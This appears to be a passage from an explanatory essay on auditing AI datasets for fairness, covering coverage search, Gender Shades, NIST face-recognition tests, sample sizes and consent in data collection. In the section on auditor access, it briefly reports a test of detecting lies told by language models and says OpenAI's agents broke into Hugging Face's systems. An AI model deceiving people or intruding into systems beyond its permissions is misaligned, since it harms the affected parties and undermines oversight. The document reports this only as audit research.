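Asudeh and colleagues define a pattern as any choice of values for some or all of the attributes, such as "women", "women over 80" or "women over 80 at the bedside". A pattern is uncovered if fewer records match it than a threshold, here 30. Every narrower pattern within an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so listing them all would obscure the finding. The useful output is the maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered if the auditor drops any one of their attributes.

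The simplest of their search methods works from the general to the specific:

1. Count all the records. There are 20,000, so the search goes on.
2. Fix one attribute at a time. The smallest of the six counts is 800, for people over 80, so all six patterns pass.
3. Fix two attributes. Eleven of the twelve patterns pass. "Over 80, bedside" has 21 scans, so the auditor records it as a maximal uncovered pattern.
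4. Fix all three, but skip the two patterns inside "over 80, bedside". The other six pass, and the search ends.

The method avoids generating a pattern twice by putting the attributes in a fixed order and filling in only those that come after the last one already filled in. If the order is sex, age, position, it generates "women over 80" from "women" but not from "over 80".

This search skips only two of the 27 patterns, but in a large dataset, finding one gap early can let it skip thousands. When most patterns are covered, it wastes time counting them. Asudeh and colleagues also offer a method that goes straight down to an uncovered pattern, climbs to the most general uncovered pattern above it, and rules out everything above and below that one. No method is fast in every case, because the list of gaps can be exponentially long.

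In the COMPAS data, each attribute value on its own met the threshold of 10 records, but the search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined just two attributes. One of these was widowed Hispanics. The data included only two, both repeat offenders, so a model could easily learn that all widowed Hispanics reoffend.

Even the four attributes in COMPAS, with two sexes, four age bands, four racial categories and seven marital statuses, make 2 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 224 full combinations. Putting 30 people in each would take 6,720 people, nearly the size of the dataset, spread perfectly evenly. Adding district as a fifth attribute, with ten values, would raise the requirement to 67,200. Including patterns that leave attributes open, the original four attributes make (2+1) × (4+1) × (4+1) × (7+1) = 600 patterns. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 yes/no attributes and a threshold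 of 50, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns.

One recommendation is to settle for a lower level of detail, such as every pair of values. COMPAS has 102 pairs, and each person counts towards six of them, so as few as 840 well-chosen people could put 30 in every pair. Finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard in general, but repeatedly adding the kind of person who fills the most remaining gaps gets reasonably close. In the Airbnb sample, only one gap involved a single attribute and fewer than 40 involved two, so the list of broad gaps is manageable even when the full list isn't.

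### Who chooses the groups

The search covers only attributes that someone recorded and chose to include. Asudeh and colleagues leave that choice to a human expert, who also has to rule out unrealistic combinations such as teenagers with graduate degrees. The choice of cut-offs also matters, since a band for everyone over 80 can hide a gap among people over 90. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues avoid bands by checking whether the dataset holds enough records similar to a given person's.

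A more serious problem is that the groups people care about may not be the ones whose share of the data affects the model. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They then retrained its last layer on sets of fixed size in which a group's share varied from 0% to 100%. The model did equally well on old patients whether the retraining set contained only old patients or none. By contrast, a model trained on skin images was almost 10% less accurate on those from one source if its retraining set had none from that source.

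They explain this by the distance between groups in the model's internal representation of the images, comparing patients with the same diagnosis. If the network represents old and young patients with fluid on the lungs in similar ways, scans of either group can train it for both. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, a is then close to zero and the mix of groups in the training data hardly matters. In two large radiology models, the type of image separated patients most, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the retraining data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the image or the imaging procedure raised average accuracy across groups by about 3 percentage points.

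For the triage model, this suggests that the shortage of bedside scans may matter more than the shortage of old people, but it does not show that 800 scans of over-80s are enough. Alloula and colleagues' X-ray model had already trained on a random part of the same collection, presumably including old patients, before they varied the mix. When they trained models from scratch, the mix had larger effects, though again mainly for groups that the network represented differently. They also warn that a null result for "white" against "non-white" is weak evidence about the ethnic groups inside those categories, and that developers could misuse such findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised people. An auditor can reasonably measure the separation before asking for more training data, but still needs enough test scans from each group to confirm that the model works for that group.

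### What over-sampling costs the majority

With a fixed budget, every extra scan of an older person replaces a scan of someone younger. In the worked example, moving from a proportional mix to the best one raises the younger group's error term from 1.11 to 1.33 and lowers the older group's from 10 to 4. Rolf and colleagues found that real trade-offs were often mild too. On all five datasets, the overall error was nearly flat across the middle range of mixes, though the errors of individual groups could change considerably. The overall error rose sharply only at the extremes, for example when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin-lesion training set. Within the flat range, developers can reduce the worse-served group's error with almost no increase in the overall error.

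The loss in overall accuracy is not always so small. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's density sample raised the overall error by 5%, perhaps because a linear model has one set of coefficients for everybody, so adjusting them to fit unusual people better worsens the fit for typical people.

Adding scans instead of replacing them preserves the majority's data but can still reduce the model's accuracy for the majority. When Rolf and colleagues removed a study that supplied 7,401 of 16,965 skin images and contained no malignant lesions, the model's ranking score on the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. This contradicts their formula, in which more data from any source always helps.

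Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can also harm small groups, by subjecting them to undue surveillance or bypassing their consent. They add that developers should ask why if a group's best share of the training data is far above its share of the population. The labels or measured features may suit that group badly, in which case better measurements would be more useful than extra data of the same kind.

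### Whether synthetic records can fill a gap

Generative models can produce artificial scans of scarce kinds of patients, which might avoid both the cost and the difficulty of finding enough people. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, work out when this should help. They consider two groups and a yes/no label, which gives four cells: the ill and the healthy members of each group. If ill members of the smaller group are scarce, training fits the boundary between "ill" and "healthy" to the other three cells, and the model misses more of that group's illness. Under certain conditions, adding synthetic data until every cell matches the largest narrows the gap between the groups in the share of ill people detected. As the sample grows and the generator's error shrinks, the gap approaches the one that real balanced data would give.

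The generator's error is the weak point, because the generator learns from the same real records. With only 21 bedside scans of people over 80, it can learn little about how disease varies among them, so it may produce 5,000 variations on 21 patients. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, conclude that synthetic data is poorly suited to many of its proposed uses, and point out that users generally can't tell which properties of the real data a generator has reproduced. *MedEqualizer* (2025) requires synthetic health data to preserve the patterns within each subgroup, which is hardest to check where there are fewest real records.

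A model can also learn to recognise traces left by the generator of its synthetic training data. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites evidence that detectors of faked video pick up on traces specific to one generator, and that fairness gains from synthetic faces may not carry over to real footage. If most of the triage model's training images of ill over-80s were synthetic, it could learn to associate the generator's traces with disease.

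Results on chest X-rays are mixed. Moroianu and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic X-rays before real ones and compared them with classifiers trained only on real images. For subgroups defined by sex and race or ethnicity, the fairness gap stayed at 0.149 on MIMIC-CXR and fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on CheXpert, a change well within the margins of error. For a second set of subgroups, the gap fell by 5.5% to 25.4% on three datasets and rose by 6.8% on PadChest. The clearest benefit was a smaller gap in underdiagnosis between groups on every dataset.

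*D3G* (Hickmon, 2025) used generated pictures when classifying photographs instead of in training. An existing image model compared each photograph with generated pictures of, for example, doctors of different races, ages and sexes. Accuracy at naming people's professions rose by less than one percentage point whichever attribute the pictures varied. It was highest, at 96.76%, when the pictures varied gender, compared with 96.52% without pictures, a difference of about five correct answers in 2,000. Hickmon tried 101 settings for how much weight to give the pictures and reported the best result, so some of that gain may be luck.

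Ma and colleagues do not recommend exact balance as a general rule, because it can reduce accuracy too much. Their method tries different amounts of synthetic data in each cell and tests each mix on real records only. Among the mixes that meet an accuracy limit, it keeps the one with the smallest estimated gap. Testing on real records is a sensible safeguard, but it requires enough of them from the group in question. The health authority would have to collect more real bedside scans of over-80s before it could tell whether the synthetic ones had helped.

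## The view that results for each group should be audited

Some auditors would judge the triage model by its mistakes on people over 80, regardless of what share of the training scans came from that group. A missed pneumonia does the same harm whatever the share, and Alloula and colleagues' X-ray results suggested that the make-up of the data doesn't reliably predict which groups the model will make errors on.

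Outsiders can also use this approach. Developers rarely share their training data, but anyone with black-box access to a product can run a disaggregated evaluation without the developer's help, using test items with known answers and known group memberships.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a face was a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked who appeared in two benchmarks for face analysis, IJB-A and Adience. IJB-A came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had set out to make it geographically diverse. Adience was designed for classifying gender and age. Buolamwini and Gebru gave each person one of six skin types from a scale that dermatologists use, and counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

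Both benchmarks consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because people in these countries tend towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour and their parliaments include many women. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type.

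| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a skin-type label | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

The new benchmark is a coverage sample and mirrors no real population.

Buolamwini and Gebru then ran products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each tended to do better on their own populations.

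| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by skin type alone or by sex alone would have hidden much of this. Face++ was wrong on 16.5% of darker faces, but that figure averages its very good results for darker-skinned men with its very bad ones for darker-skinned women. Its 21.3% error rate on women's faces averages those same very bad results with fairly good ones for lighter-skinned women.

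On a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, the same group error rates would give an overall error of 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM, each less than half the overall error on the parliamentary portraits.

The African portraits might simply have been worse photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and included both lighter and darker faces. They found the same pattern there. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on the other groups.

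The three companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. All three original companies had released new versions, with error rates 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women and 5.7 to 8.3 points lower overall, so the gains for the worst-served group did not reduce overall accuracy. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

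Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This fits the idea that publicity drove the named companies' improvements, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

The scoring rule can greatly affect the measured error rate. On its replica of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, but IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

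### NIST's tests of face recognition

Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's sex from one photograph, but people widely cited it as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. Face recognition compares two photographs by turning each face into a list of numbers and scoring how similar the lists are. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

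Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured false positives and false negatives for NIST. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from US government files, including mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans, but some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, and old people and children had more than middle-aged adults.

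Grother and colleagues argue that most academic studies hide this pattern by comparing groups' false negative rates at equal false positive rates. That amounts to giving each group its own threshold, while nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody.

A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 may sound harmless, and for unlocking a phone it might be. In a search, though, the system compares one photograph with everyone in a database, or gallery, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which it updated in December 2025, works through a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women match falsely once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and no woman ever matches a man. The expected number of false matches per search is then

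women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008.

A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches, while a thousand searches for men who are not in it would produce about 8, even though the gallery holds four times as many men.

Face recognition error rates can differ greatly between groups. With one threshold for everyone, an algorithm that NIST uses as an example falsely matches Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one of every 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 in about one of every 72. In its search tests, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches of Eastern European women give a false match. At that setting, the rate for East Asian women can be about 200 times higher. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than 3 times that of Eastern European women. NIST warns that these search ratios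 depend on the gallery of photos searched, which has nearly nine times as many East Asian women as West African women.

In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) reports a false match in 1 of every 16 searches of East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The gallery has 5.5 times as many of those women as of those men, and adjusting for this reduces the ratio between the two rates from about 80 to about 15. So the imbalance NIST found in 2019 persists in some current products, although some developers have greatly reduced it. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives, which causes more missed matches for everyone.

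Police searches often work differently, because the software has traditionally returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, with no threshold. If the suspect is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, so the algorithm's false positive rate is 100% for every group and the differences above don't matter. A mistaken identification then depends on whether the officer who looks through the candidates picks one of them. Grother describes the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, and treats the algorithm and the human reviewer as a single system with a single false alarm rate. To learn whether police searches endanger some groups more than others, an auditor would have to test officers as well as software. Some police searches now apply a threshold, and in those the algorithm's own group differences matter again.

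### How many test cases a group needs

NIST can search with 858,098 photographs. The health authority has 80 test scans of people over 80. Suppose the triage model misreads 4 of them, an error rate of 5%. The textbook margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/80), or 4.8 points, which gives a range of 0.2% to 9.8%. But that formula works badly when errors are few, because it treats the observed rate as if it were the true one. A better method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p for which the observed 5% would be unsurprising:

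|0.05 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/80).

The solution runs from 2.0% to 12.2%. The model might be excellent for the very old or it might misread one scan in eight.

If the error rate for younger people is 3%, the auditor will want to know whether the over-80s really fare worse. The number of scans needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With only 80 scans of people over 80, that chance would be below 25%.

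Large gaps take far less data to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the model were right for 95% of younger people and 70% of the over-80s, about 30 scans per group would be enough. Gender Shades included 271 darker-skinned women, which was plenty to detect gaps of 20 to 35 points but would have been too few to detect a gap of two points.

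The estimate is even less precise when the auditor measures only one kind of error. The share of pneumonias that the model misses depends only on patients who have pneumonia. If one in ten of the 80 patients has it, the figure is based on eight scans, and a single miss changes it by 12.5 percentage points.

### Many groups and borrowed strength

The more groups an auditor checks, the more likely it is that chance will produce a difference that looks real. Suppose an auditor tests 20 groups of 80 scans each and the true error rate is 5% in all of them. The measured error rates of the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 9 percentage points by chance alone. If the auditor runs a significance test on each group with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

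The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It is safe, but for 20 groups it raises the 1,500 scans in the example above to about 2,900. An option that needs fewer scans is to choose a few groups in advance on medical grounds, treat everything else as exploratory, and use fresh scans to retest any group whose results look bad.

Statisticians can also borrow strength, which means using results from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. A basic version takes a weighted average:

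estimate = w × (group's own error rate) + (1 − w) × (overall error rate), with w = T² / (T² + S²).

Here T is how much true error rates vary between groups, and S is the chance error in the group's own rate. For the over-80s, S is 2.4 points. If T is 2 points, w is 0.4. With an overall rate of 3%, the estimate for the over-80s is then 3.8% instead of 5%. The estimate's typical error drops from 2.4 points to about 1.5 if the over-80s resemble the other groups as closely as T implies.

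That proviso is awkward for an audit. As a group gets smaller, w shrinks and the method pulls the group's result closer to the average, so a tiny group that the model serves terribly can look ordinary. Auditors who use such estimates should print the raw counts beside them. They can also use data from more suitable groups, for example by fitting a trend across age bands instead of pulling every group towards the overall rate.

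### What access adds

More test cases do not solve every problem. Goyal and colleagues gave their simulated auditors two tasks besides estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. In both, the researchers varied how many answers the auditor could collect, how large a neural network it could train to analyse them, and how much of the audited model it could see.

More queries cut the typical error in estimating the gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This test slightly favors outside auditors, because a gap in average predictions can be measured without correct labels. An auditor comparing error rates also has to pay for those labels.

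In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes/no answers did no better than guessing, however many they collected. The auditors were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the model's raw score raised their result by 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input by 0.05. Outside testing therefore depends on the developer answering honestly. A company that recognised an auditor's test images could pass the audit without improving its product.

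The third task was to detect lies told by large language models. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. But the score of auditors with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose, and that auditors may be able to use more of one to make up for less of another. In practice, auditors can end up with little of all three. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

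### Objections and replies

A test doesn't measure results for groups it leaves out. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that an earlier NIST study of gender classification used country of origin in place of ethnicity, and that none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Their own benchmark includes no parliaments from Asia or the Americas. NIST's search results by group cover only adults born in four regions.

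Supporters can answer that an audit of training data also misses groups nobody thought to count, and that adding a group to a test takes much less work than rebuilding a training set. Bergman and colleagues suggest starting from where people will use the system and asking which differences between those people matter for the task. For the Portuguese hate-speech detector, that means sampling each community whose use of hateful language differs, though not necessarily in proportion to its population.

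A bad result also does not show what caused it. Buolamwini and Gebru could not say why the products failed on darker-skinned women. They thought skin colour might not be the whole explanation, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. None of the companies described that data.

The usual reply is that finding the cause is the developer's job, and the three companies' quick improvements suggest that developers can often find it. Outsiders can also get a clue from the type of error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on image quality, so a high rate for dark-skinned people may come from underexposed photographs, and a high rate for very tall people may come from a badly angled camera. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data had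 too few people from the group.

The hardest objection is that a group result is only as good as the benchmark behind it. When Bergman and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks, about a third built on existing datasets and about a third used material from the web, so new benchmarks may have the same gaps as their sources. Developers can also tune a product to a known test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released their benchmark when the companies updated their software, but their paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild it, as IBM did. To guard against such tuning, NIST keeps its test photographs secret.

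Critics have also faulted NIST for using photographs that are much cleaner than those from cameras in real use. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every kind of poor quality, but replies that large differences in false positives appear even with good portraits. That is a fair defence of the finding that the differences exist, but it doesn't show how large they would be on blurred street footage. NIST says poor images could make them larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm.

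The health authority has the same problem. Another 1,500 scans of people over 80 from the same two city hospitals would narrow the error bar but would not correct for who attends those hospitals.

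## The view that how data was obtained comes first

Suppose the health authority drew its scans at random from every archive in the region, so that exactly 10% came from people over 80, and the triage model worked equally well at every age. Auditors who check shares, counts or error rates would have little to object to. Some critics would still ask whether the patients had agreed. If the hospitals had sold the scans to a company without telling anyone, these critics would call the dataset unacceptable whatever its age mix.

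Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, base this view on medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki declaration of 1964 helped establish informed consent, the rule that researchers must explain a study to people and get their agreement before including them. Prabhu and Birhane argue that this rule eroded once researchers could copy millions of photographs from the web. They list six large image datasets, including ImageNet, and report that none contains any images taken with consent.

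Leaving out names, which collectors often cite as a defence, does not always prevent people in pictures from being identified. ImageNet contains covert photographs of women on beaches, and Prabhu and Birhane easily identified many of the women through reverse image search. They included teachers, medical professionals and professors.

A chest X-ray is much harder to trace than a face, so this danger is smaller for the triage model. The argument from consent still applies, because a patient who agreed to a scan for a cough did not agree to help train a product. US research rules allow a looser form called broad consent, in which people agree once to future research whose details are not yet known. Prabhu and Birhane still consider it a basic safeguard, and a hospital could ask for it at admission.

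### 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane's audit led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a well-known dataset for research on recognising objects. It held 79 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its category names came from WordNet, a database of English words, and its makers had not removed the slurs. Prabhu and Birhane found pictures of people filed under racist and misogynistic terms.

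After the press covered the findings, the curators took the dataset down. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that the dataset was too large and the images too small for people to check by eye. Checking one image per second without a break would take two and a half years.

The curators withdrew the dataset because of its labels, so the withdrawal doesn't show that they accepted the argument about consent. About 23% of the pictures, or 18 million, contained people, and fixing the labels would not have supplied those people's consent. By then, researchers had already made two popular datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from the same pictures, and those stayed in use after the withdrawal.

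### Faces gathered for the sake of diversity

Unlike Tiny Images, Diversity in Faces was meant to make AI fairer. IBM released it in January 2019, less than a year after Gender Shades had named the company. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Diversity in Faces* that in six of eight existing collections, more than 80% of the faces had lighter skin. They took 970,000 faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and described each one with ten sets of measurements, such as skin colour, estimated age and the distances between facial features. Researchers could use these measurements to work out how varied a collection of faces is.

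NBC News obtained a copy of the dataset, and Solon reports in *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* how photographers reacted to learning that their work was in it. One, who had taken more than 700 of the pictures, said that none of the people in them had any idea their images were being used this way. IBM promised to remove pictures on request, but photographers had to send a link to each one. Because IBM had not published a list of the pictures, hardly anyone could make a valid request. IBM defended the project as non-commercial research to make face recognition more accurate, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

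The pictures carried Creative Commons licences, under which photographers let others reuse their work without paying. Prabhu and Birhane call it a fallacy to treat such a licence as consent. The licence covers only the copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and doesn't show whether the person in the picture agreed to anything. The organisation that issues the licences has written that copyright is not a good tool for protecting privacy.

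IBM's dataset is no longer available. Illinois residents sued IBM and four other companies over it under a state law on biometric information. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the plaintiffs agreed with IBM and FaceFirst to end those cases, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google won because the events at issue had not happened mainly in Illinois. So none of the cases produced a ruling on whether IBM had needed the consent of the people in the pictures.

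In 2019 Google wanted videos of people with darker skin so that the face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone would work for them. Workers from the staffing company Randstad asked people to take part and gave volunteers $5 gift cards. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* repeats what two unnamed people had told the *Daily News*. One said that Randstad had sent workers to Atlanta to focus on black homeless people, and that no Google manager was present when the order was given. The other said that workers in California had been told to find homeless people and students because the gift cards would probably attract them. The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019) reported that the city of Atlanta alleged confusing and aggressive tactics, and that Google suspended the programme.

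If these accounts are right, people can sign and be paid without making the choice that informed consent is meant to protect. Someone who badly needs five dollars and has heard a confusing explanation is in a poor position to refuse. The AI Now Institute, a research group, links the episode to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

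### The case for staying out

Fair pay and a clear explanation would have answered most of the complaints about Google, but not the objection in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017), which is to the purpose of the technology. Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, points out that half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition database, and that police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who joined the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein expects police to use any improvement against black people and concludes that black people have no reason to help. Software that fails to recognise them may even give them some temporary cover. Hassein would rather ban police use than improve the data.

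NIST's later tests weaken the point about cover. Missed matches hide people, but the tests also found unusually many false matches among people born in East and West Africa, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. If gaps in the training data are partly to blame, as NIST thinks possible, leaving black people out could expose them to more wrongful suspicion.

The case for a ban still holds despite this, and the false matches arguably strengthen it. But if the only reason for a ban is that the software is unreliable, the ban is no longer justified once the software improves. Woody Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science quoted in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, says face recognition is harmful when it is inaccurate and becomes more oppressive as it gets more accurate. Hassein's main objection is to who controls the system, so it would still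 apply if accuracy improved.

Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, quotes Hassein with approval but does not herself say that any group should stay out of a dataset. She criticizes the way companies talk. After Gender Shades, Microsoft announced a more accurate product and IBM a more varied dataset. Hoffmann argues that such responses replace the question of whether to build a system with the question of how to improve it, so that the word "no" has almost disappeared from data ethics. Events partly contradicted this while she was revising the paper, when IBM announced that it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to police. She mentions this in a note and adds that the long-term effects are unclear.

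The argument for refusal is strongest where the people in the data have little control over a system that others will use on them. It is weak for the triage model, because an old patient gains nothing if the model reads their scans poorly and misses their pneumonia. The same patient could reasonably refuse if an insurer wanted to use the scans to set premiums.

### What a collection audit asks

An auditor can't tell from the scans whether patients agreed to their use, so the collectors have to write it down. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. They modelled it on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) is a completed form for a set of photographs that Sony collected. The table applies the main questions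 from its seven parts, in order, to the 20,000 training scans, with invented answers.

| Part | Main questions | Answers for the chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why does the dataset exist, and who paid for it? | Two hospitals took the scans to treat patients. The health authority later paid to turn them into training data. |
| Composition | Whom does it describe? Is it a sample, and of what? Could anyone identify a person in it? | Patients of two city hospitals, with 4% of scans from people over 80. Names are gone, but a date and a rare implant could identify someone. |
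| Collection | Who gathered it, when and for what pay? Did an ethics board review it? Did people know and agree, and can they withdraw? | Radiographers took the scans over six years. An ethics board approved their reuse without consent. Posters informed patients, who received no payment and can ask the hospital to delete a scan. |
| Preprocessing and labelling | What did the collectors remove or change? Did they keep the originals? | They dropped blurred scans, mostly from the bedside, but kept the originals. Software took the labels from radiologists' reports. |
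| Uses | What is the dataset for, and what should nobody do with it? | Triage research. The contract does not mention insurance. |
| Distribution | Who gets a copy, and on what terms? | One software company, for five years. |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and passes on withdrawals? | The hospitals delete scans on request, but nobody tells the company. |

These answers reveal problems that a comparison with the census would miss. The company could sell its model to an insurer, and the data of a patient who withdraws stays in the company's copy. Even a well-run withdrawal process has limits, as people in Sony's dataset accepted that withdrawing would not affect software others had already developed from their data.

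In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar document for language data, called a data statement. It records which variety of a language the texts are in, who wrote or spoke them, who labelled them and in what situation people produced them. For the Portuguese hate-speech detector, an entry reading "mostly Brazilian Portuguese" would have exposed the problem. The triage model would benefit from a data statement too, because its labels come from written reports. An auditor would want to know who wrote those reports and for whom, and whether "no change" in a hurried note means that the lungs are still healthy or that they still show last week's pneumonia.

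Both documents are the collector's own account, so an auditor also needs to see the consent forms and contracts behind them.

### The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the fullest attempt so far to combine consent with diversity. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Participants sent in photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas most fairness research relies on other people's guesses about these traits.

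Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median pay for people in the pictures was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. When someone withdraws, Sony replaces their picture with a similar one where it can and tells users to delete the old version. Software painted over bystanders and details such as number plates, and reviewers checked the results by hand.

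The terms of use also give participants some protection against uses they might object to. Users may not train models on the pictures, except to detect or reduce bias, and may not use them to evaluate tools for law enforcement. This partly meets Hassein's objection, but it depends on users following the terms, since Sony records who downloads the data but does not track what they do with it.

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets that researchers had used to test fairness. Most came from the web. The creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them, though withdrawn datasets often still circulate in altered forms. Only four datasets came with any mention of consent from the people shown, and Xiang and colleagues consider FHIBE the only one with robust consent for testing AI.

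They then ran existing models on the pictures. On tasks such as detecting faces and outlining bodies, people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the best-served groups. People over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst-served groups. The pattern varied between models. One face detector did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, and another on a group of men with European ancestry.

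FHIBE's detailed records helped Xiang and colleagues investigate why models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women. They traced the gap to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model more accurate when hairstyles change, without collecting more photographs of women. Detailed records about a few willing people can therefore sometimes replace mass collection from a whole group.

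The records also helped explain a conflict between benchmarks. Models were better at finding people with darker skin in FHIBE pictures, but better at finding people with lighter skin in pictures from FACET, an older dataset. For one model, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone when they looked only at FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body.

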